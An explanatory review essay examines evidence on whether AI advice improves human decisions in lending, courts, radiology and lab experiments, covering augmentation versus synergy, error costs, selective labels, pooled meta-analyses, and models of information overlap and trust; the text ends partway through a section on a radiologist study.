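# Do AI-Assisted Decisions Make People More Efficient? The Evidence on Algorithmic Advice and Human Judgment

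## How the quality and cost of an AI-assisted decision are measured

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, score, recommendation or drafted answer that a computer system gives to a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors receive a probability of disease, judges a risk score for a defendant, recruiters a ranking of applicants, and office workers a draft they can edit. Organisations buy these systems hoping their staff will decide better, faster or more cheaply.

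*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. For each application, a machine-learning model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The application then goes to a randomly chosen loan officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, then follows or overrides the recommendation.

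Whether the model makes this officer more efficient depends on whether efficiency means fewer mistakes, less time per application, or a lower cost to the lender per application, including the cost of mistakes. People often treat these measures as the same, but one can improve while another gets worse. If the half-hour conversation turns up information the model did not have, the decision becomes more accurate but takes longer. The conversation saves the lender money only if the mistakes it prevents cost more than half an hour of the officer's wages.

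### Two baselines

Whether AI advice appears to help depends heavily on what the assisted person is compared with. One baseline is a person deciding the same kind of case without advice, and the other is the AI's recommendation carried out unchanged. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, uses these baselines to define two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the assisted person does better than the unassisted person. Synergy means that the assisted person does better than both the unassisted person and the AI alone.

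One set of experiments in that review shows how far the two can diverge. Participants tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, while people who saw the AI's prediction reached 69%. The advice raised human accuracy by 14 points, but the assisted people were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The same researchers repeated the design with bird photographs, where people alone scored 81% and the AI alone 73%. Together they scored 90%, which counts as synergy because it beat both. Without the AI-alone figures, both experiments would look like successes, and the hotel reviews would look like the bigger one.

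The fair baseline depends on what the organisation is free to do. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that augmentation is a sensible thing to measure. A court that must have a judge decide on bail benefits if the judge decides better with a score than without one, even if the score alone would have done better still. But a lender that could legally let the model approve loans is paying for an officer's time on every application, and augmentation alone does not justify that expense.

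Most of the evidence concerns only the weaker standard, augmentation, which is whether people do better with AI than without it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later and largely automated review of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 comparisons between assisted and unassisted people. Only 171 of these also measured the AI alone. Both reviews found augmentation without synergy on average.

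### What a case costs

Accuracy and speed can be put on one scale by pricing both. The simplest version is:

cost of a case = (wage per minute × minutes) + (error rate × loss per error)

In this invented example, a loan officer costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and the average wrong decision costs the lender $200.

| Who decides | Minutes | Cost of time | Error rate | Cost of errors | Cost of a case |
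|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 10 | $10 | 10% | $20 | $30 |
| Officer with advice, less accurate | 6 | $6 | 13% | $26 | $32 |
| Officer with advice, more accurate | 6 | $6 | 9% | $18 | $24 |
| AI alone | 0 | $0 | 11% | $22 | $22 |

In both assisted rows the officer works 40% faster, but the lender loses $2 a case in one and saves $6 in the other, so the time saved does not settle whether the advice made the decision more efficient. The four minutes saved are worth $4, which equals the cost of a two-percentage-point rise in the error rate at $200 an error. Advice that pushes the error rate above 12% therefore costs the lender more than it saves. The cost of each error matters as much as the error rate. If a mistake cost $100 instead of $200, the faster and less accurate officer would cost $19 a case, against $20 for the officer alone.

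In the bottom row, the officer with good advice makes fewer mistakes than the AI alone (9% against 11%), which counts as synergy in accuracy. The AI alone is still $2 cheaper, because six minutes of the officer's wages cost more than the organisation saves by removing two points of error. If the organisation may automate the decision, the officer would need to remove more than three points of error to justify the wages. These figures leave out the price of the AI system, which would raise the cost in every row but the first.

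Assigning the same loss to every error is also too crude for most real decisions. The lending researcher Tian Lu, interviewed in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), separates the borrower who gets a loan and defaults from the good borrower whom the lender turns away. These mistakes cost different amounts and harm different people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a default costs $350 and a wrongful refusal $100. An officer working alone who makes 4 bad approvals and 6 wrongful refusals in 100 cases has error costs of $20 per case, as before. With advice, the officer makes 6 bad approvals and 3 wrongful refusals. Total errors fall from 10% to 9%, but error costs rise to $24 per case. Six minutes of wages bring the total to $30, so the advice saves no money even though the officer is faster and more accurate.

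Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology and bail decisions, a rare mistake can have extremely serious consequences, so a person who catches a few of those mistakes may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They ask researchers to report measures that combine time, money and the consequences of different errors. Few studies do, and pooling their results does not produce such a measure. The 2026 review converts completion times, error rates and quality scores to a common statistical scale, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy. The cost of a single case also leaves out effects beyond that case, such as a change in the officer's own skill.

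### What each kind of study can show

A laboratory experiment gives the cleanest comparison. The researcher chooses cases with known answers, assigns participants at random to work with or without advice, and runs the AI on the same cases, so one experiment provides all the figures needed to calculate augmentation and synergy. The weakness is the setting, because the tasks and arrangements researchers pick may not resemble the ones organisations use, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn. The participants may be doctors, students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), and some experiments judge accuracy on as few as 15 images.

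A randomised field trial compares ways of making decisions in real work, where money or liberty is at stake, and what it shows depends on which groups it includes. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. This is strong evidence about the algorithm alone and the human process alone. It reveals little about a loan officer who works with an algorithm's score, because the experiment compares the algorithm with the human process.

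In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) measured the value of giving lenders extra discretion on top of a machine-generated score. They worked with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit and use such scores to decide how much credit to extend. Half of the firms, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider for adjusting the recommended credit line. Randomisation matters because lenders that give their staff discretion also tend to pay and organise them differently, and an ordinary comparison would attribute the effects of those differences to discretion. Customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more for the firms with the slider, but only among very opaque customers, meaning private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Costello and colleagues note that the experiment did not compare human decisions with machine decisions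 and was too short to show long-run effects.

A trial of augmentation has to show the advice in some cases and withhold it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses a court study of this kind to compare a judge's decisions made with and without a risk score, and to compare both with the score's own recommendations. Even a well-run trial measures only how people react to one system at one time. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, points out that advisers might rely on a tool less if it raised more false alarms, so a result from the trial period may not hold afterwards.

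Before-and-after comparisons are the weakest of these designs because other things can change between the periods. At the Zhejiang lender, officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have decided with AI advice since then. But the officers in the last period were different people, who came from other institutions. By then, regulators had also capped the company's interest rates at 24%, which limited the AI's ability to charge risky borrowers more, and stiffer competition had pushed the company towards new kinds of client. A change in profit between the periods would reflect all of these changes as well as the change in how decisions were made. Chen and colleagues instead compare each officer's decision with the AI's recommendation on the same loan, which removes these differences but creates others.

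### When the right answer is itself an opinion

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct decision. In medicine, the reference answer is often another judgment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, lists several sources for the labels that researchers treat as truth, all of which can be biased: an expert's reading of a scan, a laboratory measurement such as a raised troponin level after a heart attack, or a proxy such as the cost of a patient's care as a measure of their need for it.

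Expert labels can be a misleading standard for judging AI-assisted decisions. If an AI learned from one group of radiologists' readings and a panel of similar radiologists supplies the answer key, the AI and the key may share mistakes. A doctor who follows the AI into a shared mistake is then marked right, while one who correctly overrides it is marked wrong. "Accuracy" in such a study means agreement with the panel. How much that matters depends on how good the panel is, which researchers usually cannot tell from the study itself.

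In hiring and selection, there may be no agreed right answer to measure a decision against. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on choosing medical students, describes the lack of consensus on what makes a good doctor, which the field calls the criterion problem. Researchers have often used supervisors' ratings instead. An algorithm that accurately predicts those ratings is predicting what supervisors like, and a recruiter who follows it will look accurate when judged by the same ratings.

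Even in lending, where a borrower either repays or does not, the chosen outcome can be a poor measure of a decision. When firms in the slider experiment competed with others for a customer, those with extra discretion took on worse credit risks than the control group but also won more future orders. Their judgment was poor when measured by credit risk. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders were weighing risk against sales, while the model was built only to predict risk.

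### Outcomes that nobody sees

The other measurement problem arises even when the right answer is a matter of fact, because the decisions being studied determine which outcomes can be observed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An employer sees the performance only of the people it hires, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial date only if the judge releases that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) analyses this problem in bail decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the core difficulty in testing AI where only humans are currently trusted to decide.

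In an invented example, loan officers approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those default, a rate of 10%. A new model would also approve 700. Of these, the officers approved 600, of whom 48 defaulted, and refused the other 100. The lender's records don't show how many of those 100 would have defaulted. The model's default rate would be about 7% (48 in 700) if none had and about 21% (148 in 700) if all had. It would be lower than the officers' rate only if fewer than 22 of the 100 had defaulted.

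A simple shortcut is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same income, debts and credit history. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, write it as P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), where X is the recorded information, y is whether the applicant would default, and a is whether the lender observes the outcome. This means that among people with identical records, those who would repay and those who would default have the same chance of approval. The assumption fails when an officer overrides a score because of something outside the record. Research on assisted decisions aims to measure the value of officers who learn something useful in an interview, but the assumption becomes less reliable as their private information improves.

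Without the assumption, the data often support only a range, like the 7% to 21% above. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm. Its method gives a single figure only if data are missing at random and every kind of applicant has a real chance of approval.

A lender can get better evidence by approving some loans at random, though this means making some loans it would normally refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a micro-lending business, and they argue that testing a new score only on previously accepted customers is misleading. An earlier score rated those customers least risky, so the tests overstate how well the new score would do on all applicants. Courts can hardly release defendants at random to collect similar data.

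A decision can also change the outcome it is meant to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from selective labels, because even an approved case shows the outcome of only one possible decision. In Zhejiang, the officers granted larger loans than the AI recommended, with lower average interest rates (14.5% rather than 18.2%) and longer terms (about 25 months rather than 17). To estimate what the AI alone would have earned, Chen and colleagues scaled each borrower's actual repayments to the AI's recommended amount and applied its interest rate. This assumes that borrowers would have repaid just as reliably at a higher rate over a shorter term.

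On that basis, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and 13,377 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The gap is less than 2%, and a modest change in the assumption could reverse it. Chen and colleagues describe the officers' average contribution as positive in their introduction, but their results show a negative average and a median close to zero, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The sample also includes only approved loans. When an officer refused an applicant the AI would have accepted, the comparison leaves out both the loss avoided if the applicant would have defaulted and the profit missed if the applicant would have repaid.

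## What the pooled experiments show

The 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024 come from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Participants classified images, predicted house prices and wrote code, among other tasks. The review included only papers that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. Many experiments tested several kinds of advice or used several measures of success, so the review contains 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

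### The average result

Researchers cannot directly average a rise in correct diagnoses with a fall in the error of a price forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g ≈ (average score with AI − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula adds a correction for small samples, which would otherwise exaggerate the difference. For example, if unassisted people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and assisted people average 75%, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Where a lower number is better, as with minutes or errors, the reviewers reversed the sign, so a positive g always means assisted people did better.

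Assisted people scored 0.64 higher than unassisted people (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the human or the AI, whichever did better alone (interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the invented test, those differences would be 6.4 points and 2.3 points. An organisation that cared only about the measured outcomes would, on average, have done better to give the whole task to the stronger of the two, provided it knew which one that was.

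The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain. Assisted people were more accurate than both baselines in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks. The 0.64 gain over unassisted people may also be too high, because less precise experiments tended to report larger gains, as one would expect if journals prefer to publish successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the synergy results.

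### Which tasks gain and which lose

In decision tasks, where people choose between set options or give a number, synergy averaged −0.27. In creation tasks, where they write or make something open-ended, it averaged 0.19. The creation average comes from only 34 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so these experiments do not establish that people and AI create better together than either does alone. The difference between the two kinds of task is still statistically significant.

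Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and an AI than decision tasks are. A writer can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Dividing the work does not guarantee a gain, though. In one experiment, the AI summarised online posts and people edited its drafts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, while summaries written without the AI scored 5.8.

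The difference is larger when the experiments are split by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Augmentation showed the opposite pattern, with advice raising people's performance by 0.74 when the AI was stronger and by 0.40 when it was weaker. A stronger AI therefore helps people more, but people using it still do worse on average than the AI alone.

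Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. When people alone do better than the AI alone, their performance is the baseline for synergy, so any improvement counts. When the AI does better, people using it have to beat the AI's performance, and even a large improvement on their own may not be enough.

### Do better judges know when to trust the AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues also offer a psychological explanation, suggesting that people who are better than the AI at a task are better at telling when to trust it. They cite the bird photographs, where people outperformed the AI and did better still with its help, and the fake hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people and assisted people did worse than the AI alone.

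The original experiments fit this explanation only in part. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 crowdworkers each label 30 items. A simulated AI answered 22 of them correctly, getting 19 of the 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of the 10 items from two difficult groups. One set of participants worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning on each difficult item about how often the AI got that kind of item wrong.

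The bird synergy came from the participants who saw the warnings, and the 69% accuracy of assisted people on the hotel reviews also matches that condition. Without warnings, the AI's answers produced no significant overall gain in either task, and they reduced accuracy on one of the difficult bird groups, two similar species of woodpecker. People who worked alone could tell the two species apart, but people who saw the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes. Adding the warnings restored accuracy. The participants were better than the AI at identifying birds, but without warnings they often failed to recognize when to distrust it.

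The hotel review experiment shows that a warning may not be enough either. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right only 20% of the time on one kind of review, a participant could be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answers on both difficult groups would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. But the warned participants did not improve significantly on the difficult reviews. Their gain came from the ordinary ones, where Cabrera and colleagues found that they relied on the AI more.

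A third task, labelling satellite images, fits the explanation better. People were about 90% accurate on their own, and when they had the AI's help, they corrected its errors in the difficult groups without any warning. But they had little to gain from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and neither form of advice significantly changed their overall accuracy.

The pattern in the pooled results could also arise if people are equally good at judging advice in every task but favour their own answers. The invented example below covers 100 cases in each of two tasks. When the person and the AI disagree, the person keeps their own answer 90% of the time if it is correct, and switches to the AI's answer 50% of the time if the AI is correct.

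| | Person better alone | AI better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Person alone, correct | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone, correct | 70 | 80 |
| Assisted person, correct | 83 | 79 |

The assisted person treats advice the same way in both tasks, but beats both baselines in the first and falls short of the AI in the second. The gain over working alone is also larger in the second task (9 points, compared with 3 in the first), as it is in the review. The averages therefore cannot show whether better judges are also better at using advice. To find out, researchers would have to record separately how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

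### Few participants could learn from their mistakes

People can learn when to trust an AI by finding out afterwards whether they or the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers to see which experiments allowed this. Only 10 included a condition with outcome feedback, in which researchers told participants the right answer as they worked. A typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Every comparison came from a laboratory or an online study.

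The re-analysis is most relevant to explanations of why the AI reached its answer. The original review found that explanations made no difference on average. When Berger and colleagues separated the experiments by whether participants received feedback, explanations were associated with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

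This evidence is correlational, since none of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. A single paper, with tasks on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied 36 of the 98 comparisons with feedback, so something else about its tasks could account for part of the difference. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for each factor in the original review one at a time, and the direction of the result held, but this cannot rule out unrecorded factors.

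In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, participants moved towards the more accurate AI over time when they had informative signals about its quality, but not otherwise. This makes learning a credible explanation, and it suggests that short experiments may understate what experienced users could achieve. But those users may not get the feedback they need. A loan officer may wait months to see whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

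### When a mistake is not evidence of bias

Researchers often blame poor results with AI advice on people, saying they "over-rely" on the AI when they follow wrong advice and "under-rely" on it when they reject good advice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many experiments cannot support such claims, because the participants did not have enough information to work out the best answer.

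Their main example is an imagined study in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how common delays are. To use invented figures, suppose the AI correctly labels 80% of both delayed and punctual flights. If 50 flights in 100 are delayed, it issues 50 delay warnings and 40 are right. If only 10 are delayed, it issues 26 warnings and 8 are right. A sensible person who cares equally about both kinds of mistake should follow the warnings in the first case and ignore them in the second, but participants can't tell which case applies. In the second case, those who trust the warnings will be wrong on 69% of them and will look biased, although the instructions gave them no reason to distrust the warnings.

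Hullman and colleagues argue that to judge a decision fairly, researchers must tell participants what they can choose, how each choice will be scored, and enough about the odds to work out the best choice. Researchers must then compare each decision with the best one available given that information. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

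Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. This sample overlaps only partly with the 74 papers in the larger review, so the proportion there may differ. The bird and hotel-review experiments have a related fault that Hullman and colleagues found repeatedly. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate and then showed them one that was right 73% of the time.

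The objection does not invalidate the pooled averages. Hullman and colleagues accept that if a randomised experiment finds higher accuracy with AI than without it, the AI caused the improvement. Likewise, if an assisted group scores below the AI alone, that difference is real. But the objection does weaken the inference that people did badly because they reason badly, since better instructions might have changed the result.

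### What happens as the AI improves

The 2024 review's search ended in June 2023, so the systems it covers predate current models. Of its 370 comparisons, 65 used simulated answers, like those in the bird experiment, instead of a working AI. The 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues shares almost no studies with the first. It draws on 420 papers and estimates augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy estimate comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without 8 outliers, so it does not show that the shortfall has grown since the first review.

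Humans checked the newer review's automated work on 30 papers at each stage, which the researchers call a sanity check. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably tested models that developers have since replaced. Even so, the same pattern has appeared in two sets of studies that barely overlap, one mostly on older predictive systems and the other entirely on generative AI.

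If the pattern holds, the shortfall will grow as AI improves. The AI was stronger than the people in 249 of the 370 comparisons (about two-thirds) in the 2024 review. If it were stronger in 90% of them and the two subgroup averages stayed at −0.54 and 0.46, average synergy would fall from −0.23 to about −0.44. People would still gain from the advice, probably more than before, but the AI alone would more often do better than the two together.

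There is also a simple arithmetical reason to expect this. Suppose the AI is right in a share A of cases. A person reviewing its answers corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct answers. The person improves on the AI only if

c × (1 − A) > w × A

If an AI is 73% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors can wrongly change up to 18% of its correct answers before the final results are worse than the AI's alone. At 90% accuracy the limit is under 6%, and at 98% it is about 1%. A reviewer who improved an older system's results could therefore worsen those of a more accurate new one, even with the same skill.

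In the 2024 review, however, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from the first half of 2023, although the 2023 figure is not significantly different from zero. People may have become better at working with AI, or researchers better at designing the experiments. But the AI's advantage over the participants also shrank. By a rough subtraction of the review's averages, the AI was about 0.85 ahead of unassisted people in the 2020 papers and only 0.14 ahead in the 2023 papers. The later experiments may show more synergy because the AI in them was easier to beat.

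People and AI together can outperform either alone even when the AI is the stronger of the two, if people do something other than accept or reject its answers. In one image-classification experiment, a model classified the images for which its estimated reliability was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. People alone scored 67%, the model alone 75% and the combination 84%. In another experiment, physical therapists assessing rehabilitation patients gave the AI feedback on the features it was using, and the AI then produced the assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87% and the AI with their feedback 93%.

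## What advice adds to what a person already knows

The physical therapists in that last experiment presumably improved the AI's assessments because they had information about their patients that the AI had not used. The same condition applies when an AI advises a person. An accurate prediction adds little for a doctor who has already reached the same conclusion, and it can do harm if the doctor mistakes it for new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula.

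### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss from a decision if the person made the best possible use of it. The loss can be a count of mistakes or their cost in money. Let H stand for everything the person knows about a case and A for the AI's advice. Then v(H) is the value of the person's own information, v(A) the value of the advice to someone who knows nothing else about the case, and v(A,H) the value of having both. The marginal value of the advice is what it adds to the person's own information:

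v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Testing an AI on its own measures v(A), but an organisation buying an assistant for its staff needs to know v(A|H), the value the AI adds to what the staff already know. If the AI mostly repeats what they know, v(A|H) is close to zero however accurate the AI is. Making an AI better at spotting things that doctors already see can raise its accuracy but adds little for the doctors who use it.

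The marginal value can also be much larger than v(A), as Amin and colleagues show with the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. In a population of 100,000, 100 people are ill. The doctor flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy people, so someone the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The chance is the same for someone the AI flags. But if the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, they both flag 49 of the ill people and only about 10 of the healthy ones, so someone they both flag has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

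Suppose a missed case and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, so treatment makes sense only above a 50% chance of illness. Using only the doctor's flags or only the AI's, the best policy is to treat nobody, which leaves 100 ill people untreated, so neither set of flags has any value alone. With both, the doctor can treat the 59 people who have two flags, missing 51 ill people and treating 10 healthy ones. The number of mistakes falls from 100 to 61, so the marginal value of the advice is 39 mistakes avoided.

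### When the advice repeats the evidence

If the AI instead reads the same test result as the doctor and flags exactly the same people, the second flag adds no information, and the chance of illness stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the two flags are independent will still believe it is 83.1%. That doctor has counted the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Acting on that belief, the doctor treats all 1,069 flagged people, 999 of whom are healthy, and misses the 30 ill people whom neither flagged. That makes 1,029 mistakes, compared with 100 without the advice.

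Amin and colleagues' main result covers both versions of the example:

gain from assistance = marginal value of the advice − loss from misusing it

The marginal value can't be negative, because a person can always ignore the advice. But the loss from misusing the advice can exceed the marginal value, which makes the gain negative. When the AI repeats evidence the doctor already has, the marginal value is 0 and misuse causes 929 extra mistakes, so the gain is −929.

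In symbols, where Y is the truth and L(Y, d) is the loss from making decision d:

E[L(Y, d_H)] − E[L(Y, d)] = v(A|H) − E[L(d\*, d)]

Here E means the average over many cases, d_H is the best decision the person could make alone, d\* is the best decision given both sources, and d is the person's decision after seeing the advice. The last term measures how far d is from d\*. The equation holds in this form for a family of loss functions that includes squared error, the usual measure for forecasts. For a count of mistakes, as in the disease example, the version in words still holds if "misuse" means the extra mistakes a person makes by not making the best use of both sources.

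The formula assumes that the unassisted person makes perfect use of their own information, which real people don't. A tired radiologist can overlook a clear shadow on an X-ray, and an AI that points it out adds something even though it used the same image. Whether advice is redundant therefore depends on what the person has taken from the evidence.

### How overlap changes the result

Amin and colleagues measure redundancy by imagining that all the evidence about a case comes in small pieces, or cues, such as a laboratory result or a pattern in an image. Information overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

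overlap = cues that both have / cues that the AI has

If an AI uses ten cues and the doctor already has six of them, the overlap is 60%. A doctor who double counts gives those six cues twice the weight they should have.

In one model, a person estimates a quantity from equally informative cues, and the loss is the squared error. When the AI is weak, each cue it repeats does about as much harm as each new cue does good, so its advice has roughly no net effect when the person already has half of the AI's cues. With less overlap, even a person who counts the repeated cues twice gains from the advice. With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a stronger AI adds enough new information to offset the double counting. At very high overlap, a person with advice is never more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, however strong the AI is.

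The table applies Amin and colleagues' formulas to three levels of overlap. An AI strength of 1 means the AI has as many cues as the person. The calculation assumes that the person learns as much about the case from their cues as from general experience of similar cases.

| Overlap | Person alone is most accurate | Person with advice is most accurate | AI alone is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
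| 45% (low) | Never | Strength below 1.55 | Strength above 1.55 |
| 67% (middling) | Strength below 0.68 | Strength 0.68 to 1.10 | Strength above 1.10 |
| 85% (high) | Strength below 1 | Never | Strength above 1 |

On these assumptions, high overlap begins at 75%. In the middle row, an organisation that tries a weak AI will see its staff get worse and might reasonably abandon the idea, although a stronger AI would have helped them. That help lasts only a short time, because the AI alone soon becomes more accurate than the person using it.

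In every row, the AI alone eventually becomes more accurate than the person using its advice, but only because the person double counts information that both have. Someone who combined their own knowledge with the advice correctly would never be less accurate than the AI. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to allow for the overlap, and training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

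They also argue that overlap depends more on the field than on the model. If developers improve an AI by letting it draw more cues at random from the same pool of data, the share of its cues that doctors already have stays roughly constant. That share would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of data or if doctors began to look at different information.

### Adding trust to the model

People don't always give advice its full weight, even when they fail to notice that it repeats their own evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add trust as a second parameter. Trust is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of the weight that correct reasoning would give it under the person's own beliefs about overlap. A value of 1 means full weight and 0.5 means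 half. For a person who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI does harm when

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

At full trust, the danger from double counting begins at 50% overlap, as in the first model, but at half trust it begins only at 75%, because the person gives less weight to the repeated evidence. Persuading staff to trust an AI fully could therefore make them less accurate if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know. But a person who distrusts the AI also makes less use of good advice, so the AI alone overtakes the assisted person sooner. The boundary for high overlap also moves in this version, so there is always some range of AI strength in which the assisted person does best, unless the overlap is total.

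Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they saw the AI's answer, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight they should have.

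The two models fall under different cases of the theory. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time. Workers who used Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

Kong and colleagues simulated the effect of better-calibrated trust by applying a rule to the questions on which worker and AI disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, calibrating trust recovers "almost nothing" according to the paper's abstract, and the detailed results show a loss of 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute the loss to the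 workers' ability to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule did not take into account.

These results are better evidence about trust than about double counting, because the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, which left the workers little evidence to count twice. The data rule out the possibility that the workers ignored overlap completely, but they do not show how much the workers allowed for it. The difference between the models is also evidence against the idea that overlap is mainly a property of the field. The subject still mattered, since overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

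The low trust figure may not be entirely the workers' fault. Kong and colleagues calculated the weight the AI deserved from its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at each question, but the workers saw only its response. Hullman and colleagues' objection applies here, because people can't give advice the right weight if nobody tells them how reliable it is.

### A test with 227 radiologists

Chest X-rays are a better test of double counting because the radiologist and the AI look at the same picture. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Most came through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

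The radiologists assessed X-rays under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It matters because an X-ray can be ambiguous. A cloudy patch is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

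The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each of a list of medical conditions. The radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 example predictions before they began. For each patient, they reported their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad X-ray findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. To measure how advice changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient, the researchers had 33 participants read 60 patients' cases under all four experimental conditions, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

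Accuracy was judged against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the participating radiologists' judgments scored 0.88. The participants therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and the AI's predictions contained useful information that most of them had missed in the same image.

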